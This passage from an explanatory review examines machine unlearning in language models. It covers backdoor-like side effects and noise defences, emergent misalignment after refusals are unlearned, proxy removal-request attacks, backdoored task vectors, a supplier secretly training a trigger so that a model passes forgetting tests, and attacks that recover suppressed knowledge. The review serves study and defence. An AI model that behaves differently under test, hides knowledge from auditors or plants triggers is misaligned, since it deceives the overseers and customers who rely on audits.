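where H is the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the activations, and Tr(H) is the sum of its diagonal entries. This sum is positive if the loss curves upwards around the current activations, which the researchers assume. Since NPO also raises the loss, they conclude that it acts like noise in the activations. But many other changes would raise the loss as well, so the conclusion doesn't follow from the formula alone. The researchers add a measurement. After either kind of unlearning, one of the model's layers reacted less to added noise than it did in the original model, as they would expect if its input was already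 noisy.

### What the theorem says

The researchers next derive how an inserted word affects the answer. Let q be an ordinary question and q′ the same question with a forget-set word in it. They assume that the word shifts the activations at random:

h(q′) = h(q) + s, with s drawn from N(0, ηI)

This means that each activation moves by a small random amount, with an average of zero and a variance of η. Let J be the table of slopes that records how much each output number changes when each activation changes. For a small shift, the output changes by approximately J^T s, where J^T is J with its rows and columns swapped. Since adding and scaling normally distributed numbers gives another normally distributed number, the change in the output, Δ, follows

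Δ ~ N(0, η J^T J)

Suppose there is one activation and one output number, with a slope of 3 and η of 0.04. The activation typically moves by 0.2 (the square root of 0.04), so the output typically moves by 0.6. If the scores of the top two answers differed by less than that, the inserted word could easily change which one the model picks.

The theorem implies that a model with a larger η is more fragile. In RMU, a longer target vector (a larger c) should have this effect, and the researchers found that accuracy on the altered questions fell as they increased c. Developers therefore face a trade-off between robustness and forgetting, because RMU needs a larger c to forget effectively in deeper layers.

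The theorem describes random disruption better than it describes a backdoor. Any inserted word shifts the activations, so the same formula would apply to a model that had not undergone unlearning, presumably with a smaller η. A trigger tied to a fixed target should also push the activations towards that target, but a shift that averages zero has no preferred direction. In the unlearned models, the shifts did centre near zero along the two directions in which they varied most. The accuracy tests are better evidence that unlearning causes the fragility, because the original model handled the same altered questions without trouble.

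### Adding noise as a defence

The retain term trains the model to treat harmless text as before, so if forgetting resembles a backdoor attack, this term resembles the defence. Dang and colleagues strengthen it with random noise augmentation (RNA). The retain term uses the frozen original model as its reference, and RNA adds a little random noise to one layer of that model, so the unlearned model learns from slightly different targets each time. This should make the unlearned model less sensitive to small shifts, including those caused by forget-set words.

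A second theorem estimates how often RNA fully cancels the effect of an inserted word, so that the word no longer raises the loss:

P ≈ 1/2 − (1/π) × arctan( √(η/ν) / (1 + R) )

Here ν is the variance of the added noise, and R compares how sensitive the loss is to the activations with and without the inserted word. If η equals ν and R is 1, the formula gives about 35%. (Based on the variances in the paper's own proof, the formula should use √(1 + R²) instead of 1 + R, which lowers the figure to about 30%.) More noise raises the probability, but never above one half, so the guarantee is weak.

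RNA did better in the experiments than the theorem guarantees. On average, it restored 66% of the lost accuracy for the methods that misdirect activations and 52% for those based on NPO or DPO. Individual methods ranged from 18.5% to 91.4%. The DPO model that had been reduced to guessing improved from 24.9% to 56.0% accuracy. Scores on ordinary questions barely changed, and scores on the hazardous questions rose by a few points at most. RNA also helped with real questions on related subjects, raising Llama-3-8B's accuracy on college biology after RMU from 34.7% to 60.4%.

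RNA did not help RMU on Zephyr-7B when the inserted text was a phrase typical of the forget set, and adding too much noise lowered accuracy again. Models trained with RNA also relearned the hazardous material faster.

### Limits of the comparison

A backdoor attacker typically picks a trigger that nobody else would think of and an output that serves the attacker. In an ordinary unlearned model, the triggers are the everyday vocabulary of a topic that the developer has announced, and the output is an error that benefits nobody. Dang and colleagues say they do not mean that the model learns "a new malicious capability". Their experiments show that unlearning can tie certain words to disrupted answers, not that its users intend harm.

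A dishonest developer could use an undisclosed forget set to replace the announced topic with a secret one, such as a brand name. The developer could also choose a target that replaces the random error with a useful one, much as Huu-Tien, Nguyen and colleagues used a positive-sentiment target to change how a model judged film reviews. People outside the company can also cause harm. In *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning*, a malicious user crafts a removal request that makes the model worse for everyone else.

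### Unlearning refusals

Side effects can also reach a model's safety training. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) describes the best-known example, emergent misalignment, in which narrow training produces broad misbehaviour. After researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, looked for a similar effect from unlearning. They wanted a model to stop refusing requests in one domain, as a company might for a specialised chatbot, but keep refusing in the others. They collected the model's refusals to prompts from that domain and used them as the forget set for NPO. Planted avoidance would usually add refusals, so the study is relevant to how unlearning spreads, not to avoidance itself.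 They also use "emergent misalignment" in a milder sense, to mean a drop in refusals outside the chosen domain.

The experiments used Mistral-7B and a Qwen model of similar size from Alibaba. Unlearning cybersecurity refusals had fairly limited effects on other refusals. Mistral's refusal rate fell from 67% to 6% on cybersecurity prompts and from 94% to 64% on general safety prompts. Qwen's fell from 93% to 10% on cybersecurity, but only from 98% to 91% on general safety. Qwen's largest side effect was on sensitive content, where its refusal rate fell from 35% to 25%.

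Unlearning refusals on safety did much more damage. The table gives refusal rates in per cent, including those from a second experiment in which Mushtaq and colleagues added retain data.

| Domain | Mistral: before | Mistral: after | Mistral: with retain data | Qwen: before | Qwen: after | Qwen: with retain data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (the target) | 94.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 | 98.0 | 18.3 | 16.1 |
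| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 | 93.0 | 13.0 | 55.0 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 | 100.0 | 62.0 | 70.0 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 96.5 | 94.0 | 100.0 | 71.0 | 83.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 16.7 | 26.0 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 37.5 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 35.0 | 7.0 | 12.3 |

In both models, the refusal rate ended up even lower on cybersecurity than on the target. General knowledge barely declined. Without the retain data, Mistral's MMLU score fell from 59.1% to 58.0% and Qwen's from 71.7% to 71.5%, so a customer who checked only that test would have noticed nothing.

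Ordinary fine-tuning on compliant answers caused similar damage, so the damage is not unique to unlearning. The domains may also overlap more than their names suggest. The safety prompts came from general collections of harmful requests, and an older OpenAI model sorted them into categories, so some may have resembled requests in other domains.

### Overlap and damage

Mushtaq and colleagues suspected that the damage spreads between subjects that the model represents in similar ways. They recorded the original model's activations on 200 prompts per domain at its fifth layer, an early layer where, according to previous work, the computation that determines whether a model refuses begins. From these they computed a main direction for safety and one for cybersecurity, and compared each with the activations for the other domains. In Mistral, the cybersecurity direction was most similar to the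 activations for safety prompts, while the safety direction overlapped with all the other domains. This matches the pattern of damage, which was mostly confined to safety after unlearning on cybersecurity and was broad after unlearning on safety.

The match is suggestive, but it rests on only two unlearned domains, and the researchers give no correlation coefficient. Mistral is also an exception, because its refusals of toxic requests hardly fell after safety unlearning. The spread may also occur because domains share a refusal mechanism. Mushtaq and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a single direction in a model's activations can control many kinds of refusal.

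Studies of factual knowledge provide firmer measurements, and they find that unlearning does more damage to facts closer to the forget set. *GONE* (2026) groups retained facts by how similar their activations are to those of the forget set. After unlearning, the probability of the correct answer differed by 10% between the most similar quarter of the facts and the least similar. *PreUnlearn* (2026) finds that damage fades with distance from the forget set in every setting tested. The amount of damage also depends on the method and the topic. Gradient ascent was among the most harmful methods, and across 100 forget sets it did about twice as much damage in the worst case as in the mildest.

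Removing hazardous knowledge also lowers accuracy on related questions. *RippleBench* (2025) tests models on questions at increasing distances from the hazardous biology they have unlearned. Every method lowered accuracy near the target, and with nearly all methods accuracy recovered further away. Accuracy fell much less on neighbouring questions than on the exact hazardous ones, even when the neighbouring questions covered the same topic in different words. Average MMLU scores had hidden this pattern. *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* also reports losses of harmless knowledge that standard benchmarks miss.

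An auditor cannot always use real-world links between facts to predict where forgetting will spread. *PrivUn* (2026) studied personal details in emails from Enron, an American energy company. When the forget set contained only 5% of the details due for removal, one kind of attack could recover fewer than 1% of those in the set and fewer than 1% of the rest. The forgetting had spread beyond the set, but it did not follow obvious links such as who knew whom.

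Even a perfect removal should cause some loss near the target. A model retrained without certain examples may do slightly worse on similar ones. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) therefore compares unlearned image classifiers with retrained ones and counts only the additional loss as collateral damage. Several unlearning methods still lowered performance on examples close to the forget set where retraining would have preserved it. Retraining a large language model is usually too expensive, so an auditor has no such baseline.

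### How far retain data helps

In their second experiment on safety, Mushtaq and colleagues combined NPO with ordinary training on refusals from the affected domains and on harmless instructions. As the table shows, this fully restored Mistral's refusals on cybersecurity but recovered less than a third of the refusals it had lost on bias. Qwen regained about half of its lost refusals on cybersecurity and none on privacy. The method also requires the developer to know which domains need protection.

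The link between overlap and damage suggests how to choose retain data. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measures how close the model's activations on each retain example are to those on the forget set, finds that unlearning damages the closest examples most, and uses those examples more often in training.

Mixing in harmless data may also hide a side effect instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. In a similar experiment with insecure code, the misbehaviour returned when the prompt asked for answers formatted as code. These experiments used fine-tuning,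 not unlearning, but they suggest that a clean result on standard questions may depend on how the tester phrases them.

### Can spillover give the secret away?

If a supplier has used unlearning to suppress what a model says about battery fires in one firm's phones, the model might also become vague about fires in other phones, or get an unrelated quiz question wrong when the brand name is among the options. A customer could notice these side effects without guessing exactly what was hidden, and an auditor could try to build a detector based on them.

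If a developer openly removed virology from a model, its answers about biology and medicine would also suffer. Unexplained trouble with questions about phones would be more suspicious than trouble with questions about vaccines, but it would not prove that anyone planted it, because unlearning sometimes affects distant subjects. For example, making models unlearn refusals on safety changed how they responded to prompts about bias.

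The amount of damage is also weak evidence of intent. *Confess What You Know* (2026) finds that when a forget set includes material the model never memorised, training on that material removes almost nothing and causes most of the harm to the retain set. An honest developer who puts too much in the forget set could therefore cause obvious damage. A dishonest supplier could cause much less by filling the retain set with accurate answers about rival phones and battery safety, but an honest developer would do the same to protect the model's knowledge of those subjects.

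## Has unlearning been used to suppress something nobody asked to remove?

Yes, this has been done in laboratory experiments. The closest to covert steering is a study by Li and colleagues, in which a provider carries out a valid removal request and the model also loses its knowledge of something nobody had named. Other researchers have used removal requests and tampered task vectors to plant backdoors or wrong answers. These attacks come from outsiders who have to work around the developer, whereas a dishonest developer could simply put the unwanted topic in the forget set.

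### How one removal can damage another subject

The provider in the study accepts requests to make a model unlearn named entities, such as people, brands, medical terms or social groups. An attacker wants the model to unlearn a target entity, but the provider would refuse that request. The attacker therefore requests the unlearning of other entities, which the rules allow. The provider complies, checks that the model has unlearned them, and sees nothing wrong.

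Li and colleagues attribute the damage to superposition. A layer of a language model has a few thousand activations, far too few to reserve one for each entity the model represents. The model instead represents each entity as a pattern across many activations, and these patterns overlap.

A single layer shows why overlap spreads damage. The layer multiplies a list of activations, h, by a table of weights. A training step on a requested entity A changes that table, and the output for another entity B then changes in proportion to

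h_A · h_B

The dot means that matching entries in the two lists are multiplied and the results added up. Suppose both lists have length 1. If the product is 0, the step does not change the output for B. If it is 0.9, the output for B moves 90% as far as the output for A. This is only a sketch, since a real model has many layers and its training takes many steps. But it shows that the damage depends on how similar the activations are, even if the two entities have little to do with each other.

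A human reviewer would often miss the connection. Across about 10,000 linked pairs, the names had almost no spelling in common, with an average overlap of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their average similarity in meaning was 0.657, which the researchers call moderate. A careful reader might therefore find some links suspicious, but a provider that screened only for related subjects would miss many of them.

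### The proxy experiment

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B from Meta and Qwen-2.5-7B from Alibaba. The targets came from three datasets, covering general facts, medical terms and terms for demographic groups. The attacker could request the removal of entities from a pool of up to 100,000 from Wikidata, a public database. The experiments also tested a third group of unrelated entities to check whether the model had become worse at everything.

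The researchers asked the model what each entity is, what category it belongs to and what it is associated with. A larger Qwen model scored each answer 0 (wrong), 0.5 (partly right) or 1 (right), and the researchers averaged the scores. They used only entities for which the original model had scored at least 0.5 on every question. The provider unlearned the requested entities with gradient ascent or NPO. As a control, the researchers repeated each test with the same number of randomly chosen entities.

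Across the twelve combinations of model, domain and method, the target's score fell by an average of 0.331, and the score of unrelated entities fell by 0.082. After random requests, the two scores fell by only 0.052 and 0.027. The table gives the scores before and after gradient ascent, and its last column shows the drop in the target's score after a random request.

| Model and domain | Target | Requested entities | Unrelated entities | Target's fall after a random request |
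|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, general facts | 0.842 → 0.498 | 0.830 → 0.377 | 0.760 → 0.588 | 0.023 |
| Llama, medical terms | 0.830 → 0.505 | 0.810 → 0.522 | 0.743 → 0.670 | 0.050 |
| Llama, demographic groups | 0.850 → 0.281 | 0.787 → 0.382 | 0.743 → 0.650 | 0.060 |
| Qwen, general facts | 0.840 → 0.695 | 0.828 → 0.670 | 0.725 → 0.648 | 0.043 |
| Qwen, medical terms | 0.925 → 0.683 | 0.828 → 0.718 | 0.735 → 0.685 | 0.072 |
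| Qwen, demographic groups | 0.899 → 0.623 | 0.817 → 0.635 | 0.732 → 0.678 | 0.063 |

In four of the six rows, the target's score fell more than the scores of the entities the provider was trying to remove. Qwen still retained much of what it was supposed to forget, so a careful provider would have judged the removal incomplete and trained for longer, which would have lowered the target's score further. In a separate test on Llama, one pass of gradient ascent over the forget set lowered the target's score by 0.066 and that of the requested entities by 0.033. After eight passes, the drops were 0.855 and 0.800. The provider could not find a setting that removed the requested entities but spared the target.

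The averages also hide some broader damage. On Llama with general facts, the score of unrelated entities fell from 0.760 to 0.588, a loss half as large as the target's. The researchers attribute such losses to the unlearning method, not to the attack. However, a random request with the same model, domain and method lowered the unrelated entities' score by only 0.013, so the choice of entities seems to have mattered here too. The researchers acknowledge that this control is limited, because they matched the random requests by number of entities and did not check that the model forgot both sets equally well.

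Other measurements support the superposition explanation but don't settle it. In the original Llama model, the activations for linked pairs had an average similarity of 0.263 when the names appeared in questions, about twice that of unrelated pairs. When the names appeared alone, the similarity was 0.9996, but this figure covers only layers where the researchers had already found a strong overlap, so it was bound to be high.

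An attacker doesn't need access to the model's weights. Attacks developed on a smaller public model from the same family still lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's score by 0.090 to 0.168. Attacks developed on a larger model from that family sometimes did more damage than those developed with full access to the target.

### What the damaged model says

After the attack, the model described Australia as a 2008 science fiction film, "military" as a shooter video game and "child" as a framework for building websites. Hardly anyone would believe these answers, fluent as they are, but errors on specialised subjects are more dangerous. When asked for an example of a mutation's effect, the damaged model called the sickle-cell mutation neutral, while the original model had correctly explained that it can protect against malaria.

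One of the targets was the company Nintendo. When asked what Nintendo is, the damaged model repeated the word "known". In another test, the prompt said that a spammer wanted Nintendo described as a medical technology provider, and asked how to respond. The original model declined to misrepresent the company, but the damaged model went along with the idea and cited the Wii Balance Board, a games accessory, as an example of Nintendo's medical products. These are selected examples from single runs, so they do not show how often each kind of failure occurs.

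The attack might suit a rival who wants to harm Nintendo by making a model forget what it is, but it would not suit a firm that wants to hide its own faults. The attacker also cannot control what the model says instead of the truth. The experiment therefore shows that a removal can damage knowledge of a brand that nobody named, but not that an attacker can hide only the brand's faults.

Li and colleagues warn that honest users could cause such damage by accident. As a rough guide to how much, the random requests did, on average, less than a sixth as much damage to the target as the chosen ones.

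### A defence and its cost

The researchers also propose a defence for the provider, which leaves the unlearning method unchanged and adds a step before and after it. The provider keeps a list of protected entities. When a removal request arrives, it checks which of them overlap with the requested ones. It then carries out the removal and retrains the model on correct answers about the protected entities at risk.

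The retraining could easily bring back what the provider has just removed, because the two sets of entities share activations. The defence therefore keeps pushing up the error on the requested entities and trains their activations away from those of the protected ones. It also adjusts each training step. Let a be the change in the weights that would restore a protected entity, and b the change that would restore a requested one. The defence replaces a with

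a − max(0, (a · b) / ‖b‖²) × b

This removes the part of a that points in the same direction as b. In a model with two weights, if a is (3, 1) and b is (2, 0), the result is (0, 1). The first weight doesn't change, because changing it would have helped to restore the requested entity. If a and b point in opposing directions, a stays the same.

On Llama with general facts and gradient ascent, the defence raised the target's score from 0.498 to 0.800, recovering almost nine tenths of what it had lost from the original 0.842. But it also raised the score of the requested entities from 0.377 to 0.590, reversing nearly half of the requested removal. Across domains and methods, the requested entities regained between 0.078 and 0.291 points on Llama. On Qwen, their scores changed by between −0.051 and +0.075, though Qwen had forgotten less to begin with.

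In an attack, the requested entities are decoys, so it does not matter if the model retains information about them. But the provider cannot tell an attacker from an honest person who wants private details removed, so the defence would partly undo honest removals as well. The defence can also harm unrelated entities, whose score on Llama with demographic groups fell from 0.743 to 0.650 after gradient ascent, then to 0.587 after the defence was applied.

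The provider could instead check after the removal whether the model's answers about any protected entities have become worse. Li and colleagues tested this on Llama with NPO. When they asked only what each entity is, the check missed between 25% and 35% of the entities that their overlap measure had marked as vulnerable. With all three questions, it missed between 5% and 18%. Some of the missed entities may not have been damaged, since overlap only indicates a risk. Still, the result suggests that an auditor should ask several kinds of question about a subject before concluding that the model's knowledge is intact.

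Both approaches depend on the list of protected entities. In the experiments, the list was the entire dataset the targets came from, so every target was on it. A model learns about millions of things, and a real provider would have to guess in advance which of them somebody might want to target. The defence also does nothing against a dishonest provider, which would have no reason to use it.

### Earlier attacks through removal requests

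The first attacks of this kind targeted image classifiers. *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who contributes two sets of images to the training data. One set teaches the classifier a backdoor, and the other, which is correctly labelled, hides it. The company training the classifier tests the finished version and finds nothing wrong. The attacker then asks the company to delete the second set, for example on privacy grounds, and the backdoor appears once it does.

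This attack works even if the company retrains the classifier from scratch, because the images that create the backdoor are still in the training data. Perfect unlearning therefore doesn't prevent covert steering here either. The researchers developed two effective ways to detect the requests used in this attack, but they worked less well when the company had trained separate models on parts of the data.

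*Unlearn and Burn* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined requests to delete images that had never been in the training data. Such a request would not affect retraining, but unlearning by gradient ascent changes the model anyway. By submitting subtly altered images, an attacker reduced one classifier's accuracy to 3.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and another's to 0.4% on the larger ImageNet. None of the six methods tested for verifying requests could filter out the malicious ones without also rejecting many honest ones.

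This attack is closer to sabotage than to steering, because a classifier that gets almost everything wrong would not stay in use for long. Later work on language models targeted chosen inputs. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning*, attacked models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They wanted the model to give a wrong answer with a convincing argument for it, because a reader might notice if the argument did not match the answer.

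They first fine-tuned the models to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, then picked 20 reviews that the models judged correctly. Their attacker posed as an ordinary user and requested the removal of 1% to 5% of the fine-tuning examples. An attempt counted as a success only if the model's answer was wrong and another model, GPT-5-mini, found the reasoning consistent with that answer. In one setting, a request to remove 5% of the examples, with deliberately chosen alterations, succeeded three times as often as one with random alterations. In one successful case, the model called a negative review positive and cited words such as "superior" as justification. In a failed case, the model gave the wrong answer after reasoning that supported the right one.

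Chen and colleagues also attacked ordinary language models. After a malicious request carried out with RMU, Mistral-7B lost almost all of its ability to answer the targeted questions about TOFU's invented authors, compared with about 38% after a random request of the same size. As with the proxy attack, the damage depended on which examples the attacker chose, but here the model had only recently learned the facts it lost.

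One response is to stop accepting examples from users. *From Anchors to Supervision* proposes that a requester should submit only an identifier, such as a name, and that the provider should work out what the model needs to forget. This would block attacks that depend on altered examples, but not the proxy attack, in which each request is just the name of something the provider is willing to remove.

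### Tampered task vectors

A company that uses task vectors may download a fine-tuned model that somebody else has published, calculate the task vector and subtract it from its own model. The attacker is then a different party, either the publisher of the fine-tuned model or the platform that distributes it. This attacker never touches the company's model and does not know how much of the vector the company will subtract.

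Subtraction might seem safe because it should weaken everything the fine-tuning taught, including any backdoor. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) use it as a defence. They train a simple backdoor of their own, calculate its task vector and subtract that from a model merged from several fine-tuned ones. In their tests on image models, this weakened backdoors the defender knew nothing about.

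But in *BADTV*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) built task vectors with a backdoor meant to work whether the user adds or subtracts them. They tested five language models with up to 14 billion weights on tasks such as classifying film reviews and detecting hate speech. After subtraction, Llama-3-8B classified the sentiment of film reviews correctly only 58.4% of the time, not far above guessing, so subtraction had largely removed the ability, as intended. When the trigger was present, the model still gave the attacker's chosen label 97.0% of the time. Across all five models and five tasks, the trigger produced the attacker's label between 92.5% and 99.5% of the time after subtraction.

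These rates may overstate what the trigger does. A model that can no longer do a task may give nearly every input the same label. If that is the attacker's label, the attack appears to succeed even without a trigger. Some of the image results look like this. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, several models scored exactly 11.35% after subtraction, which is the accuracy a model would get by always answering "1", because 1,135 of the 10,000 test images show that digit. The evidence that the backdoor survives addition is stronger, because those models still did the task well when no trigger was present.

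The standard backdoor detectors that Hsu and colleagues tried on the image models found nothing. The subtraction defence from *Backdoor Vectors* worked against a few types of attack but not against theirs. All of these backdoors change a label in a classification task. The researchers did not try to make a model avoid a topic in conversation.

### A developer needs no attack

A developer chooses both the forget set and what the model learns to do instead, whereas the outsiders in these studies do not control the training and so have to find indirect methods. In the film-review experiment by Huu-Tien and colleagues, the same method worked on a second model, Mistral-7B. It labelled 3.7% of negative reviews as positive before unlearning, 5.6% after unlearning hazardous knowledge with a random target, and 32.5% after unlearning it with a positive-sentiment target.

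A dishonest developer could also make a model behave differently under test. *Forgetting to Forget* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) considers a supplier that applies unlearning to an openly available model and releases it, claiming to have removed certain knowledge. The supplier secretly trains the model to keep giving the original answers when a trigger appears in the prompt. In one experiment, the material to forget came from the Harry Potter books and the trigger was a short phrase stating the current year. The model appeared to have forgotten the material until the phrase was added, although how much it then recovered depended heavily on where in the prompt the phrase stood. The researchers demonstrated the attack with both NPO and RMU.

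This is the reverse of conditional avoidance, since the trigger brings the knowledge back instead of hiding it. But it shows that a developer can train a model to pass the usual tests of forgetting and still behave differently outside them. A supplier could also use it to hide a product's faults from customers while keeping access to the information.

### Would ordinary fine-tuning do the same job?

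A sceptic could object that none of this requires unlearning. A company that runs its own chatbot can tell the model not to discuss a product's faults by adding a line to the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. It can also fine-tune the model on conversations in which an assistant denies that the faults exist. *Machine Unlearning* (2023), an early essay on the ethics of these methods, warns that autocrats and criminals could use unlearning for censorship and propaganda, but also says that simply blocking information may be unlearning's biggest competitor.

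For a company that controls the model, the objection is largely right. A system prompt takes almost no effort to write and can be as specific as the company likes, but it works only where the company runs the model. A supplier that hands over the weights cannot rely on a system prompt, because the customer writes the instructions. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the customer receives its effects along with the model.

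Fine-tuning can also be hard to detect. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, tested a defence against models whose suppliers had trained them to misbehave only after quantization, a common step in which a user rounds the weights to save memory. Once quantized, some of these models refused harmless requests, and others inserted chosen keywords into their answers. A customer who tested the model as delivered would have seen neither behaviour. The attackers needed no unlearning for this, and the defence subtracts a vector from the weights, much as task-vector negation does.

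The two techniques also overlap. *Who's Harry Potter?* and MEOW both count as unlearning, but their final step is ordinary fine-tuning on substitute answers. A supplier that used either to hide a product's faults would be doing what the sceptic recommends, even though the method is called unlearning.

The name "unlearning" gives such a supplier a respectable explanation. A developer that has announced the removal of hazardous virology has a good reason to own unlearning software and to deliver a model that is evasive on some subjects. If a customer finds signs that somebody has altered the model, the developer can attribute them to the announced removal. The files may also look less incriminating, because a forget set can consist entirely of true reports about the product, whereas a fine-tuning set full of false denials is hard to explain to a colleague.

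Unlearning can also produce failures that look like ignorance. A model unlearned using NPO and a retain term can give varied, plausible wrong answers without anyone having to write them, while a model fine-tuned on a few stock denials may repeat them suspiciously often. This advantage is uncertain, since NPO produced fluent errors on TOFU but not on hazardous biology. A developer that wants a model to praise a phone's camera and never mention its battery fires would probably get better control by writing the answers itself.

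Unlearning makes the biggest difference for outsiders, because they can file removal requests that privacy law may oblige the developer to honour. The proxy attack and the attacks on classifiers all depend on such requests. System prompts and ordinary fine-tuning give outsiders no comparable channel, since a rival firm cannot, for example, ask a developer to fine-tune a model on false statements about a competitor.

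### The untested parts

No published experiment seems to have tried to hide one set of facts about a product while preserving the model's other knowledge of it. Li and colleagues asked what an entity is, what category it belongs to and what it is associated with, so their scores measure whether the model retains any knowledge of Nintendo. A supplier that wanted to hide a phone's battery fires would need the model to keep describing the phone accurately. Facts about the fires and facts about the phone's other features share a brand name and probably many activations, so it may be hard to remove the first without damaging the second.

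Researchers also do not seem to have combined a declared removal with a secret one. With existing methods, a team could unlearn hazardous virology and a product's faults from the same model, disclose only the virology, and ask independent auditors what else was missing. Repeating the audit on a second model, fine-tuned on scripted denials about the same product, would show whether unlearning makes the avoidance harder to find. Without that comparison, the supposed advantages of unlearning for a dishonest developer are supported only by argument.

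It is also unclear how well the attacks would work outside the laboratory. Li and colleagues ran all their experiments on open models on their own computers, and the models they attacked had 7 or 8 billion weights. The attacks require a provider that changes the model's weights in response to requests from the public, so a provider that only filtered the model's answers would not be vulnerable. The experiments tested what the model could answer on its own, but a chatbot that can search the web might find the missing facts in a news report.

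## Does the suppressed knowledge stay in the model?

Suppressed knowledge usually stays in the model. Researchers who test unlearned language models hard enough can often recover most of what the models seemed to have forgotten. If a model appears to know nothing about the faults of one firm's phones, an auditor could try to recover that knowledge by rewording the question, asking it many times, rounding the model's weights or training the model a little further. All these tests rely on the fact that a model cannot give back something it no longer holds, except by guessing it or working it out from other knowledge.

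### Asking in other ways

Unlearning trains a model on particular wordings, and its effect may not extend to others. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, therefore count a fact as forgotten only if the model fails every version of a question. They used language models to write 15 paraphrases of each question, and asked the model each paraphrase both on its own and after three other questions with their answers. This stricter test of forgetting raised the measured accuracy of unlearned models by up to 43%. It also raised the original model's accuracy by 31%, because any model does better when one success in thirty attempts is enough.

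Asking the same question repeatedly has a similar effect. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a suppressed answer may still turn up now and then. If the right answer appears with probability p on each try, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 1% chance of giving the answer on each try (p = 1%), it will probably miss on a single try, but it will give the answer at least once in 300 tries 95% of the time. The questions must be hard to guess, because a model guessing at random would get a yes-or-no question right at least once in ten tries 99.9% of the time.

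Testers can also write prompts to get around the unlearning, such as by asking the model to play a role. *REBEL* (2026) automates this by having one language model rewrite its prompts until another produces the supposedly forgotten answer. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) used the same approach in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* on TOFU, the benchmark of 200 invented authors. Microsoft Research presented their study to a wider audience that November in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026).

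Gupta and colleagues compared six unlearning methods on ordinary questions. Two of them changed only the prompt, and these did badly as the forget set grew. The researchers then attacked the four methods that change the weights, using 40 questions about two of the authors in TOFU and eight styles of prompt. They counted an attack as successful if a judge model gave the response a leakage score above 0.2 out of 1. The average success rate ranged from 72.8% for NPO to 84.3% for RMU, compared with 87.5% for the model before unlearning. The same four models had passed TOFU's usual test of forgetting, with scores between 0.765 and 0.999 against a pass mark of 0.05.

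These rates probably overstate how much knowledge survived. One of the researchers checked ten responses by hand and found that the judge had scored three incorrectly. In one, the model said an author's father was an architect and his mother a journalist. The correct answer was a florist and a game developer, but the judge gave the response 0.739. Models unlearned with NPO tend to put wrong facts into familiar sentences, so a judge that rewards similar wording could score many errors as leaks. The judge's scores closely matched a measure of word overlap, but that measure has the same weakness.

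Guessing may have helped too. In the paper's main example of a successful attack, the model correctly names Kuwait City as the birthplace of the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. A model that had never read about him might well have guessed this from his name. The paper gives no success rate for a model trained without the two authors, which would have shown how much guessing and lenient scoring contributed.

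A model can also withstand such prompts and still hold the knowledge. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) tried several methods of making Llama-3-8B unlearn hazardous biology. The original model answered 69.1% of the test questions correctly, compared with 25.0% after RMU and 26.1% after SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO. Although these last two scores are similar, the researchers' most effective attack raised the SimNPO model's score to 60.1% and the RMU model's only to 28.1%. RMU also reduced accuracy on harmless expert questions close to the topic, from 100% to 26%.

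Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, recovered some of the knowledge that an auditor might conclude RMU had removed. They attacked an RMU version of Zephyr-7B with prompts that a program had optimised using the model's weights, and accuracy on hazardous biology rose from 29.9% to 53.9%. Diamant and colleagues included the same technique in their tests of RMU on Zephyr-7B, but their best attack reached only 36.4%. RMU may have changed one model more strongly than the other, but the gap still suggests that a failed attack may reflect the tester as much as the model.

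### Rounding the weights

Rounding a model's weights (quantization) can undo unlearning by accident. Unlearning often moves each weight only slightly, and rounding may erase the difference. If a weight was 0.52 before unlearning and 0.54 afterwards, both values round to 0.5 at one decimal place. If this happens to enough weights, the rounded model will behave much as the model did before unlearning.

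Singh and colleagues cite earlier work in which rounding a model's weights recovered knowledge after several unlearning methods. With their own method, JensUn, the unlearned model still answered none of the forgotten questions after its weights were rounded to 8 or 4 bits. Rounding takes little compute and requires no examples of the hidden topic, but the auditor still has to ask about the right topic afterwards.

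### Retraining on harmless text

A relearning attack is brief further training that brings back supposedly forgotten knowledge. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) finds it substantially more aggressive than attacks that rely on prompts. However, the attacker needs either the weights or a service that lets customers fine-tune the model, whereas prompting requires only a chat window.

Retraining can restore forgotten knowledge even when the training text doesn't contain it. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, retrained models on general background drawn from public articles, after checking that it contained none of the test answers. A judge model rated answers to questions about hazardous knowledge from 1 to 10. In one case the average was 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent and 6.2 after retraining, close to the original model's score. The researchers also made a model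 forget Harry Potter, then retrained it on excerpts that left out every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". The model could then name Hermione Granger again.

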